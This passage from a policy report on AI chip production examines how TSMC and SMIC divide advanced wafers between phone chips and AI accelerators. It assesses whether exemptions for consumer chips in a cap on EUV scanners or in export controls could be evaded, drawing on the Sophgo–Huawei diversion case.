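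Still, the figures support the direction of the March estimate. Quarterly N3 revenue grew by roughly 70%, or more than 5 billion dollars, between the first and third quarters of 2026. Quarterly phone revenue across all nodes grew by only half a billion dollars, and the newest phone chips were moving to N2, so AI products probably took most of the extra N3 output. Wei also named HPC and AI in April when an analyst asked what was driving TSMC to build more N3 capacity. None of this shows whether AI's share of N3 wafers is 50%, 60% or 70%.

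### What a quarter of the phone wafers would make

Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone production on N3 will use 437,000 wafer starts in 2026. At 534 good chips per wafer, the figure calculated for a typical phone chip in the previous section, that would yield about 233 million processors. This is plausible because about 1.2 billion phones are sold each year, and most use older nodes.

They then calculated that if TSMC gave 25% of those wafers, or 109,250, to accelerators, it could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or about 1.5 million more TPU v7s. The phone makers would lose about 58 million processors, roughly 83 for every extra Rubin or 39 for every extra TPU.

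A few scanners could do this work. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, 109,250 wafers need about 2.2 million passes. One current scanner running non-stop at its rated speed would complete them in a little over a year. At a more ordinary 1,500 to 2,000 passes a day, the job would occupy three or four scanners for a year. An exemption that left even a handful of scanners unchecked could therefore hide the production of several hundred thousand of the most powerful accelerators.

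The estimate implies 13.7 TPUs per wafer but only 6.4 Rubins, less than half the 14 that the simple die count gives. Like Rubin, the TPU v7 combines two processor dies, and its figure almost matches that count. But Google hasn't published the size of those dies, so the match may be a coincidence.

The other 3-nanometre chips in a Rubin server may account for part of the difference. Chiam and colleagues list the Vera CPU, the switches that link the GPUs, and signal processors for the optical cables. Nvidia supplies one Vera for every two Rubins. If these companion chips add one large die's worth of silicon per GPU, the 28 good dies on a wafer are enough for 28/3, or about nine, GPUs with their companion chips. Reducing that to 6.4 would require about 30% of dies to be good instead of 44%. That corresponds to 0.15 defects per square centimetre, which is possible for a big new chip.

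But Chiam and colleagues don't connect the companion chips to their wafer estimate or give a yield for either product, so the low Rubin figure remains unexplained. An inspector who used missing phone wafers to estimate the number of suspected accelerators could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That is a reason to set a limit in wafers or scanner passes and use counts of finished GPUs only as a cross-check.

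### How memory and packaging limit the result

Each Rubin needs 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million of them would need about 1.6 billion gigabits. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply total HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026. Chips made from the diverted wafers would therefore raise HBM demand by nearly 5% in a year when memory makers were already short of supply.

The memory for the extra Rubins could come from making fewer phones and other consumer devices. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free 27.7 billion gigabits of ordinary memory. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, and the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation, HBM4. The freed capacity could thus make 7 to 9 billion gigabits of HBM, more than four times what the extra Rubins need. A 10% cut, which is closer to what Chiam and colleagues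 expected, would free about 11 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, and that capacity could still supply the extra Rubins.

That calculation covers only wafer capacity. Memory makers would also need equipment to stack the dies, and they would have to want to switch. HBM used to be much more profitable than ordinary memory, but by March the shortage had made ordinary memory about as profitable, or more so. Accelerator firms would therefore probably have to pay more for extra HBM. If they did, even less memory would be left for phones and PCs. A carve-out that protected phone processors would do little for consumers if phone makers couldn't afford the memory.

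Packaging has turned out to be a tighter limit than Chiam and colleagues expected. In March, they wrote that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing and that wafers had become the main bottleneck. They added that TSMC had planned its CoWoS capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expected to have. But in July, Wei said that very tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth, and that the gap between supply and demand was bigger for packaging than for wafer production. Chen reported in September that CoWoS, N3 and N2 were all still short. One possible reason for the packaging shortage is that TSMC produced more N3 wafers than it had planned for, but neither Wei nor Chen gives a reason.

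In those conditions, more accelerator wafers would not immediately produce more accelerators, because the dies would have to wait for memory or packaging. Customers can partly avoid the packaging queue at TSMC. The contract packaging firms ASE and Amkor have taken on CoWoS work, and Intel has its own method, EMIB, which Google and Amazon have started using for some of their accelerators. Wei welcomed the competition, because a customer who finds packaging elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers.

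A cap would probably ease the 2026 shortages of memory and packaging, which exist because AI firms are buying as much as they can. If an agreement cut the number of accelerator wafers, some of the HBM and packaging lines built for today's demand would stand idle, and their owners would want new orders. A factory that secretly diverted wafers from phone chips to accelerators could then finish the accelerators more easily than TSMC can now. The 2026 shortages are therefore weak evidence that memory and packaging would limit cheating.

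### Turning 5-nanometre lines into 3-nanometre lines

TSMC has also increased N3 output by converting tools from its 5-nanometre family, N5. It was planning this before the 2026 shortage. In MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said that the two nodes share more than 90% of their tools and were next to each other in the Tainan Science Park, which made conversion "very easy". An analyst on the same call pointed out that TSMC had earlier converted 20-nanometre lines to 16 nanometres and 10-nanometre lines to 7.

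To convert an N5 line to N3, the factory first finishes or moves the N5 wafers already on the line. It then adds or replaces tools where N3 can't use N5's, loads new masks and recipes, and runs test wafers until the line meets N3's tolerances. The EUV scanners can stay. TSMC hasn't published a list of the changes, but N3 has finer features and more process steps, so the new equipment is probably mostly etching, deposition and measuring tools, with some upgrades to existing machines.

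The factory keeps its scanners after the conversion, but they can process fewer wafers because each wafer needs more EUV layers. Analysts usually estimate about 14 EUV layers for N5 and about 19 for N3E, a version of N3. At those estimates, the scanner time for 10,000 N5 wafers a month would be enough for about 7,400 N3E wafers. To keep the same output, the factory would need more scanners or more exposures from the existing ones.

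TSMC has given only an indirect figure for the cost of converting capacity. In January 2024 it told investors that converting N5 capacity would lower its gross margin by one to two percentage points in the second half of that year, when it would do most of the work. Revenue in that half was about $50 billion, so the cost was roughly $0.5–1 billion. This probably includes idle machines as well as new equipment. We can't calculate a cost per wafer without knowing how much capacity TSMC converted. Huang expected the conversion to lower profits in the year of the work and raise them later.

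There is no published time for converting a single line either. Installing and qualifying the tools probably takes a few months, and the first N3 wafers then need another three or four months to pass through the factory. Six to nine months from the decision to finished wafers seems a reasonable estimate, compared with three years or more for a new factory to reach full output. The programme as a whole has been gradual, with TSMC still converting N5 tools in January, April, July and October 2026.

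N5 revenue was roughly 10% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than at the end of 2025, although its share of wafer revenue had fallen from 35% to 28%. Higher prices and better productivity may explain part of the increase.

TSMC also shares work between nodes without converting whole lines. On each of its 2026 calls it mentioned "flexible capacity support" among N7 (its 7-nanometre family), N5 and N3. TSMC doesn't explain the phrase in detail, but it probably means that a line with free tools carries out some steps for another node's wafers. That would fit Chiam and colleagues' report that TSMC was moving certain N3 layers to other factories. The original version of N7 uses no EUV, so its lines could help with N3's less demanding layers and leave more room for the other layers.

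### Why a node is a poor boundary for an exemption

A cap on only the newest nodes, N3 and N2, would cover the newest AI chips but leave out a large part of AI production. Nvidia makes its Blackwell accelerators on a version of N5, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026.

The exempt lines would also give a chipmaker reserve capacity, since it could convert them to capped production within months of leaving the agreement. While still in the agreement, it could cheat by sending capped N3 wafers to an exempt N5 scanner for some of their layers. The scanner would still be in an N5 building, and its owner could truthfully list it as an N5 machine, so inspectors would have to track wafers between buildings to detect the cheating.

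An exemption for a node that makes mostly phone chips would soon be out of date. N3 would have qualified in 2025, but a year later most of its output was going to AI, if Chiam and colleagues are right. AMD already uses N2 for the main processor dies of its MI400 accelerators, though N2 might look like a phone node now because phone makers moved there early. TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, with demand from both phones and AI.

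If a cap exempted consumer chips, the wafers available to divert to AI on each node would depend on where phone chips were made. On N3 in 2026, phones and other non-AI chips use at most about two thirds as many wafers as AI does, so diverting a quarter of those wafers would raise AI output on the node by up to about 17%. By 2027, other products would use only 14% of the node, and diverting a quarter of their wafers would add 4%. But the phone chips that left N3 would then be on N2, so an agreement that monitored N3 closely because it was the AI node could miss a larger risk of diversion on N2.

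A limit attached to each scanner would avoid most of this. The parties could register every EUV scanner by serial number and count its passes regardless of the node it served, so converting a line would not change the accounting. They would still have to find out which product each pass was for.

### The car-chip shortage of 2021

Governments have previously pressed TSMC to move capacity between industries in the opposite direction. Carmakers cut their chip orders when the pandemic began in 2020, and chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics firms. When car sales recovered, the carmakers couldn't get that capacity back. In January 2021 the German economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart asking for help, and the United States and Japan also raised the matter with Taiwan. Later that month, TSMC announced that it was reallocating wafers to the car industry, even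 though its factories were full.

Most of these chips were microcontrollers, small processors that run functions such as brakes and windows. TSMC made about 30% more of them in the first half of 2021 than a year earlier. For the whole year, it expected to make close to 60% more than in 2020 and about 30% more than in 2019, before the pandemic. It didn't publish how many wafers it moved. The amount was small for TSMC as a whole, since revenue from car chips rose by about half in 2021 but their share of total revenue rose only from around 3% to around 4%.

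The first results took about half a year. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in May 2021 that the company had heard about the shortage in December and expected to meet its customers' minimum needs by the end of June. He said car chips take seven or eight months to pass through their supply chain. Many car plants were still short of chips in 2022, partly because they also depended on other chipmakers.

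These lines used older nodes and no EUV scanners, so the case is only an analogy for a cap on EUV. The timing is still informative, because TSMC already had the designs and masks for the car chips, as it has for accelerators on N3. Even with full factories and strong political pressure, TSMC took months to make a noticeable difference, and most of that time was spent processing wafers and delivering chips to customers.

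The episode also shows how little information governments had about the chip supply chain. In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chip companies about their orders, stocks and customers to find the bottlenecks. TSMC replied but withheld data on individual customers, which an exemption for consumer chips would need.

Orders were misleading during the shortage. In 2024, according to MarketBeat's transcript, Wei said customers had ordered aggressively in 2021 and 2022 because they were afraid of running out, and that TSMC didn't want to make the mistake of relying on such forecasts again. In July 2026 he joked that every customer tells him the truth, but all the truths together are not the truth. TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage. If a cap exempted consumer chips, phone makers would have a similar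 reason to order too much, and negotiators who based the exemption on declared demand would probably set it too high.

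## How SMIC makes Huawei's phone and AI chips on shared lines

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. It has no EUV scanners and prints both chips with older DUV machines, so only some of the lessons from SMIC apply to a cap on EUV.

SMIC's most advanced processes, N+1, N+2 and N+3, are all roughly in TSMC's 7-nanometre class. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes a teardown showing that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone on N+3. The research group Epoch AI reports that SMIC also uses N+3 to make the processor dies of the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026.

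SMIC prints its finest layers with immersion scanners, which are DUV machines that sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A single exposure still can't print the finest patterns of a 7-nanometre chip, so SMIC splits each layer that has them across several masks and exposes the wafer two to four times, a method called multipatterning. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), estimates that multipatterning takes one and a half to two times as many scanner-hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV.

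That ratio and SMIC's low yields (the share of dies that work) don't apply to an EUV factory. Immersion scanners are also much more common than EUV scanners, and they print many ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. But both SMIC and TSMC can put a phone chip's mask or an accelerator's mask into the same scanner, and SMIC, unlike TSMC, has good reason to hide which one it is using.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC makes

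*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The report described the estimate as conservative. Five months later, sources told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Capacity is usually higher than output, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

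Counting scanners gives a far higher figure. AEI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone. At 275 wafers an hour, each could make up to 2.4 million passes a year, or 216 million for all 90. On the rough assumption that a 7-nanometre wafer needs about 50 immersion passes, they could process 4.3 million wafers a year, or 360,000 a month, which is six times Patel and colleagues' figure for 2026. Most of the machines are probably used mainly for less advanced chips, so the count gives only a very loose upper limit. Counting EUV scanners would give a tighter limit, because those machines print only advanced chips.

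TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column on a Chinese business site, gives inconsistent figures for Huawei's share of production. It assigns Huawei 43% of a line with a target of 70,000 wafers a month and equates that share with 15,000 wafers, but 43% of 70,000 is about 30,000. SMIC may also soon have a rival in 7-nanometre production, since heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* projects that Hua Hong will make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026.

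### What share goes to AI chips

SMIC's published accounts don't show how it splits production between Huawei's phone and AI chips. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) reports that smartphones brought in 17% of second-quarter revenue, computers and tablets 16%, and consumer electronics 44%. Connected devices, industry and cars made up the rest. The breakdown has no category for AI accelerators, and the smartphone category presumably includes cheap parts from older nodes.

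In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend, because low yields on large dies made phone chips more profitable. They thought even a single-digit percentage of capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies. In their main forecast, Ascend production never used more than 20,000 wafers a month, a third of their figure for SMIC's 2026 capacity.

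Another way to estimate the share starts from the number of finished accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. It based this figure on the total memory Huawei could obtain, because memory is the main limit on production. About 1.07 million would be Ascend 950s, each with two dies of around 400 square millimetres. The other 430,000 would be older 910Cs, each with two dies of around 665 square millimetres.

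The number of wafers this takes depends on SMIC's yield, which outsiders can only guess. AEI cites yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, while TMTPost's column says the 7-nanometre yield passed 50% in 2025. The table applies both values to the Ascend 950's die and uses the same formulas for dies per wafer and random defects as the earlier comparison of a phone chip and an accelerator.

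| | 50% yield on the 950 die | 20% yield on the 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Good 950 dies per wafer | 72 | 29 |
| Good 910C dies per wafer | 25 | 6 |
| Wafers per month for 1.5 million Ascends | 5,300 | 19,000 |
| Share of 60,000 wafers a month | 9% | 32% |
| Share of 20,000 wafers a month | 27% | 95% |

Ascend chips could therefore be using anything from a tenth of SMIC's advanced wafers to nearly all of them. The share is probably nearer the low end, since SMIC also makes Kirin chips and serves other AI firms. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes how crowded the line has become. Still, nobody could detect a 5% diversion with estimates this far apart.

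Stored dies add to the uncertainty. Huawei had a stock of TSMC-made dies, which it had obtained through an intermediary. If those covered all the 910Cs, SMIC would need only 2,500 to 6,200 wafers a month for Ascend. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei could find HBM for, and a count of finished accelerators would have missed the surplus dies.

### Whether Huawei's priorities changed the split

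Patel and colleagues wrote that the low share for AI "can change quickly". They saw no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips, because Xiaomi and Oppo, two other Chinese phone makers, could still have theirs made at TSMC. SMIC could therefore switch Huawei's phone wafers to Ascend AI chips without leaving China short of phones. They didn't report that this had happened. Huawei launched the Mate 80 Pro Max, with its new SMIC-made Kirin, later that year.

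The growth in Ascend production doesn't establish that SMIC cut phone chip production to make more AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimated 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is nearly double the 2025 figure. But many of the earlier units contained TSMC dies. As that stock ran out, SMIC had to make more Ascend dies to keep Huawei's output level, and it may have done so by adding capacity rather than by making fewer phone chips.

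Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company had adjusted its capacity allocation to meet Chinese demand, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). The AI-related products he listed were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, not accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that SMIC can't give more wafers to Cambricon, another AI chip designer, without rebalancing its commitments to other important customers. This describes pressure on SMIC rather than an observed change in how it divides its capacity.

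The clearest change in the accelerators is the 950's smaller dies, which Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose to improve the yield. They also reduce the number of phone chips SMIC gives up when it switches to making AI chips. At the table's higher yield, SMIC gives up about 14 typical phone chips for each 950, compared with about 39 for each 910C.

Huawei also changed the memory in about half of its 2026 Ascends. This version, the 950PR, probably uses memory similar to a phone's instead of HBM, and has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Patel and colleagues had expected China's own HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and the 950PR is a large part of why Epoch AI's estimate is so much higher. The United States tightened its controls on HBM in December 2024, and within about a year and a half Huawei was mass-producing an accelerator that apparently doesn't use it. A carve-out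 that defined AI chips by their HBM would exempt about half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators.

### The exemption for less advanced plants

No plant in China may buy an EUV scanner, but the rules for immersion scanners are looser. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) explains that the controls bar the most advanced immersion models from the whole country but bar less advanced ones only from specific entities.

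Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers aim to ban export of DUV chipmaking and etching tools* reports that the export controls apply to individual factories, not to the company that owns them. A toolmaker needs a licence to supply a plant that makes processors at around 14 nanometres or finer, but it can ship to an SMIC plant that works on older nodes. ASML's NXT:1980 series can go to these older-node plants, even though SMIC can use it to print 7-nanometre chips by multipatterning.

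The exemption was meant to spare ordinary chips, and a building qualifies based on what its owner says it makes there. This makes the exemption the closest real example of a carve-out for consumer lines.

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) argued that the exemption was easy to evade. It described two neighbouring SMIC plants that were effectively one factory for production, because a wafer bridge (an automated overhead track) carried wafers between them. One plant made advanced chips and was on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it. The other could import tools because it declared only older processes.

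With a bridge like this, SMIC could send wafers across for a few layers instead of moving tools, much as a chipmaker under a cap could send N3 wafers to an exempt N5 scanner. One borrowed scanner, running at half its rated speed with 50 passes per wafer, could do the immersion work for 24,000 wafers a year. All the Ascend 950s expected in 2026 would need about 30,000 wafers at the higher yield.

Patel and colleagues inferred the sharing from the layout, and didn't identify any wafer or tool that had crossed. Tom's Hardware states more firmly that SMIC uses tools of this kind for its 7-nanometre chips. That is almost certainly true, but it doesn't prove that SMIC broke the exemption, because restricted firms also have machines they bought before the controls, according to CNAS. So the public evidence shows that SMIC had the means and a motive to share tools, but not how often it did. Tom's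 Hardware also says that Chinese chipmakers and authorities don't welcome audits.

The 2024 article describes other routes. A firm can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any plant. Pengjin, which was not on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. The memory maker CXMT escaped some restrictions without changing its process, after a 2023 rule changed how regulators measured the spacing of its circuits. CXMT also changed the process's label from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19.

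### Rules about companies instead of buildings

The MATCH Act, which the Dutch government opposes, would largely stop distinguishing between SMIC's buildings. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) still covers any plant in China that makes advanced chips, except existing foreign-owned ones. It also covers a plant, whatever it makes, if SMIC, Huawei or another listed firm owns it, has ever owned it or directs its production. The same rule applies to these firms' affiliates, joint ventures and research partners. The bill would therefore cover both plants on the wafer bridge. Toolmakers would need a licence to supply or service a covered plant, and the government would refuse licences by default.

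An ownership test still has a weakness, because firms can set up new companies faster than regulators can trace them. The bill therefore also bans the sale of all immersion scanners to China, regardless of performance, except to existing plants whose owners are headquartered outside the countries of concern. Inspectors can check who owns a plant more easily than what it makes, but the exception doesn't cover Chinese-owned plants that make ordinary chips.

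Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they didn't, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that under the Senate version, the controls would stop applying to a type of tool once China could meet 75% of its own demand for it.

The bill was not law as of 8 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 4 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval this required. But four days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego found the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed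 until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against it.

### The cost to ordinary chips

A rule that covers everything SMIC makes also covers chips unrelated to AI. TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026) notes that SMIC and Hua Hong rely on ASML's DUV machines for less advanced chips. Losing servicing could hurt these products sooner than the ban on sales, because ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months, according to an expert cited by CNAS.

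The main concern in *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, is memory. China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, depend heavily on ASML. Memory prices had already risen by about 90% in one quarter, and if the two companies produced less, phones, PCs and data centres would cost more. CSIS also expects China to retaliate and to speed up work on its own machines. In an earlier dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, Chinese retaliation disrupted supplies so badly that Honda plants in Mexico shut down.

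Supporters of tighter rules reply that China decided long ago to build its own chip industry and will pursue that goal whatever the United States does. CNAS accepts that ASML and other allied firms would lose sales, but considers keeping a lead in AI worth that modest loss. Patel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that American toolmakers had enjoyed some of their best years since the first controls, despite predictions of ruin. These replies are reasonable on toolmakers and Chinese self-sufficiency, but they do much less to address the worry that people who buy phones and computers would pay more for memory.

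AEI proposes a narrower rule based on what a machine can do, such as how accurately it aligns one layer with the next. This would leave simpler DUV tools on sale, and regulators wouldn't have to judge a buyer's intentions. However, it wouldn't help a plant that needs a good immersion scanner for ordinary 28-nanometre chips, because the same scanner can help make a 7-nanometre accelerator. A capability test wouldn't help at all with EUV, since the same scanners print both consumer and AI chips.

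A company-wide rule wouldn't work either for an EUV cap that exempted consumer chips. Under the MATCH Act, nobody has to judge what each SMIC building makes, because the sponsors are willing to cut off the whole company. But TSMC, Samsung and Intel all make both consumer and AI chips, so a cap on everything they print with EUV would cover their consumer chips too.

To keep the exemption, negotiators would have to exempt lines and control what moved between them. Two buildings joined by a track would count as one site unless inspectors could monitor the track. Each wafer has an identification mark, so inspectors could record which wafers entered an exempt building and check that the same ones came out as phone chips. They would also need the yield and test records that outsiders lack at SMIC. The United States exempted SMIC's plants without any such access, but the parties to an agreement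 could make access a condition of the exemption.

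## How AI dies for Huawei were ordered from TSMC through another company

Huawei got Ascend dies from TSMC as well as SMIC. The main estimates are that TSMC made between two and three million of them, years after US export controls had forced it to stop supplying Huawei. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then under US sanctions, placed the orders. TSMC made the chip even though it had the complete layout, so the case is a good test of what a factory can learn from a customer's design. It is weaker evidence about scanners, because TSMC can make 7-nanometre chips like these without EUV.

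### From the orders to the investigation

Sophgo was a working company with its own products. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* describes it as a specialist in AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, and says it was reportedly co-founded by the head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. US rules let TSMC make many chips for such a firm, but TSMC needed a licence to make the most powerful AI chips for any customer in China. Neither TSMC nor Sophgo appears to have published what Sophgo said this chip was for.

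In 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. This was a surprise because *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* (Tom's Hardware) had credited the 910B to SMIC. On 17 October The Information reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei. TSMC replied the next day that it was law-abiding and had a robust system for monitoring its exports (Taipei Times, 2024).

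TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo that month. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or finer that were suitable for AI. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the Entity List, which already included Huawei, and issued a new rule for contract chipmakers.

### What is documented and what the companies deny

TSMC said in its annual report that it had told the US and Taiwanese governments in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company (Taipei Times, 2025). TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it had analysed the package and die of Huawei's 910B, and SemiAnalysis reports that every 910B and 910C examined by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies.

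The link to Sophgo depends more on unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2025). Sophgo denied ever having any direct or indirect business with Huawei (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*). TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, which may be true of its own sales even if the dies reached Huawei through somebody else. No public account explains how they got there.

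Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained grew quickly. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers through Sophgo and other designers, a small amount compared with SMIC's production. In March 2025 CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gave a figure of more than two million dies, citing unnamed government officials. A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, estimated nearly three million. Patel and colleagues raised their estimate to more than 2.9 million that September.

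The higher figure is consistent with Huawei's reported spending. SemiAnalysis says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. At roughly $10,000 per wafer, a common estimate for this node, that is 50,000 wafers. CSIS calculates that a wafer holds about 80 of the 910B's 666-square-millimetre dies. A total of 2.9 million usable dies would require about 58 of those 80 to work, which is plausible for a mature process.

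The order was worth only about half a per cent of TSMC's 2024 revenue of $90 billion. On a node that uses EUV, one scanner could handle an order of that size in about six months.

### Two years without a public penalty

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. SemiAnalysis wrote as if the fine were already decided, though Reuters had reported only a possible fine. As of early December 2026, neither the Commerce Department nor TSMC appears to have announced a charge or a settlement.

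A fine that large would be harsh by past standards. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping over $1.1 billion worth of hard drives to Huawei, or about 27% of their value. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for $72 million of sales to Huawei, or 50% (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). At those rates, the fine for $500 million of wafers would be $136 million to $250 million. TSMC's gross margin in 2024 was about 56%, so it probably earned around $280 million on the wafers and could pay either amount without taking a loss.

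In June 2026 two US senators, one from each party, urged the administration to stop contract chipmakers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Taiwan was considering its own curbs but did not then treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026).

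### What TSMC could have known before production

TSMC's initial information came from Sophgo's own declarations. Contract chipmakers relied on such declarations and had great difficulty detecting false ones, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. Fang-Wei Lin, who co-wrote the article, is a former TSMC lawyer, so it may be sympathetic to the company. But the US government reached much the same conclusion in the rule that followed the affair, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

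The size of the order should have raised questions. Nvidia reportedly shipped about a million H20 accelerators to China in 2024. If each die was for one accelerator, Sophgo, a firm known for video analysis, was planning to sell almost three times as many. The order may have grown in steps, which would have made its size less obvious.

TSMC also had the design file, which describes every shape on every layer of the chip. A factory uses this file to check that it can print the shapes and to make the masks, and it can do both without knowing what the chip is for. The Bureau explains that contracts may forbid a factory from analysing confidential parts of the file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Performance depends partly on the clock speed, which blocks the designer switches off, and how many dies go into a package. The 910C, for example, joins two 910B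 dies.

In 2023 the Bureau told chipmakers to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but this test may not have covered the 910B. Nvidia's A100, also made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, the 910B's die would have about 44 billion. TSMC could therefore have applied the test correctly and found nothing suspicious, although it would still have needed a licence if the chip's performance was over the legal limit. Heim argues that TSMC should not have made the chip for a Chinese company, because the design was plainly for AI and might be diverted to Huawei.

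### What a trained reviewer could read from the layout

Outsiders have learned a lot about Huawei's chips from much less information than TSMC had. An enthusiast called Kurnalsalts published photographs of the bare Ascend 910 and 910B dies that were clear enough to show that the 910B has fewer AI cores. SemiAnalysis has labelled the individual blocks of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro phone chip using an image made in its own laboratory.

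With the full layout, a reviewer could count the cores and the multipliers inside them, measure the on-chip memory, and look along the edges for the dense rows of connections that HBM needs. The multiplier count times a realistic clock speed would give the peak performance, probably to within a factor of two. The reviewer would also see that the die had no camera processor or cellular modem and was six times the size of a typical phone chip.

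None of this would identify the final user, because a large AI die looks the same whether Sophgo or Huawei is going to sell it. But TSMC had another clue. It had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before 2020, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the 910. An earlier article on the site had called the 910 and 910B massively different, so a search for an identical layout would have failed. A search for similar blocks might have worked, if TSMC's contracts let it compare one customer's design with another's.

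Reviewing every product this way would be a lot of work, since TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. But most of those are small chips or use older nodes. A factory could start with large dies on advanced nodes, and would probably have a few hundred designs to review.

### What the masks, wafers and finished dies could add

The masks carry the same pattern as the design file, so TSMC could learn nothing new about the chip's purpose from them, and little from the finished wafers. Electrical tests can reveal more, such as how the processor communicates with its memory, but a customer can have those tests done elsewhere.

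Packaging would have been the clearest evidence, but TSMC probably never saw it. The Bureau points out that another company can package a customer's dies into a product more powerful than the factory expected. Huawei also bought its memory separately. Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of new US controls and their enforcement. TSMC could therefore make the processor dies and Samsung the memory without either company seeing the complete accelerator.

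Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which suppliers sent HBM into China attached to chips that didn't work. An inspector who checked only that each stack of HBM was in a package with a processor would have missed the scheme.

TSMC had no routine way of checking where the dies went after they left Taiwan. The diversion was discovered only because TechInsights got hold of an accelerator and opened it.

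### How many dies TSMC made before the discovery

Nobody has published the date of the first Sophgo wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* places the purchases in 2024. If TSMC delivered all 2.9 million dies in the roughly nine months before October, it delivered about 320,000 a month. But Baidu, the Chinese search company, had ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips by August 2023. If those also contained TSMC dies, deliveries lasted about 16 months and averaged 180,000 dies a month. Each month that deliveries continued therefore gave Huawei enough dies for 90,000 to 160,000 Ascend 910Cs, before losses in packaging.

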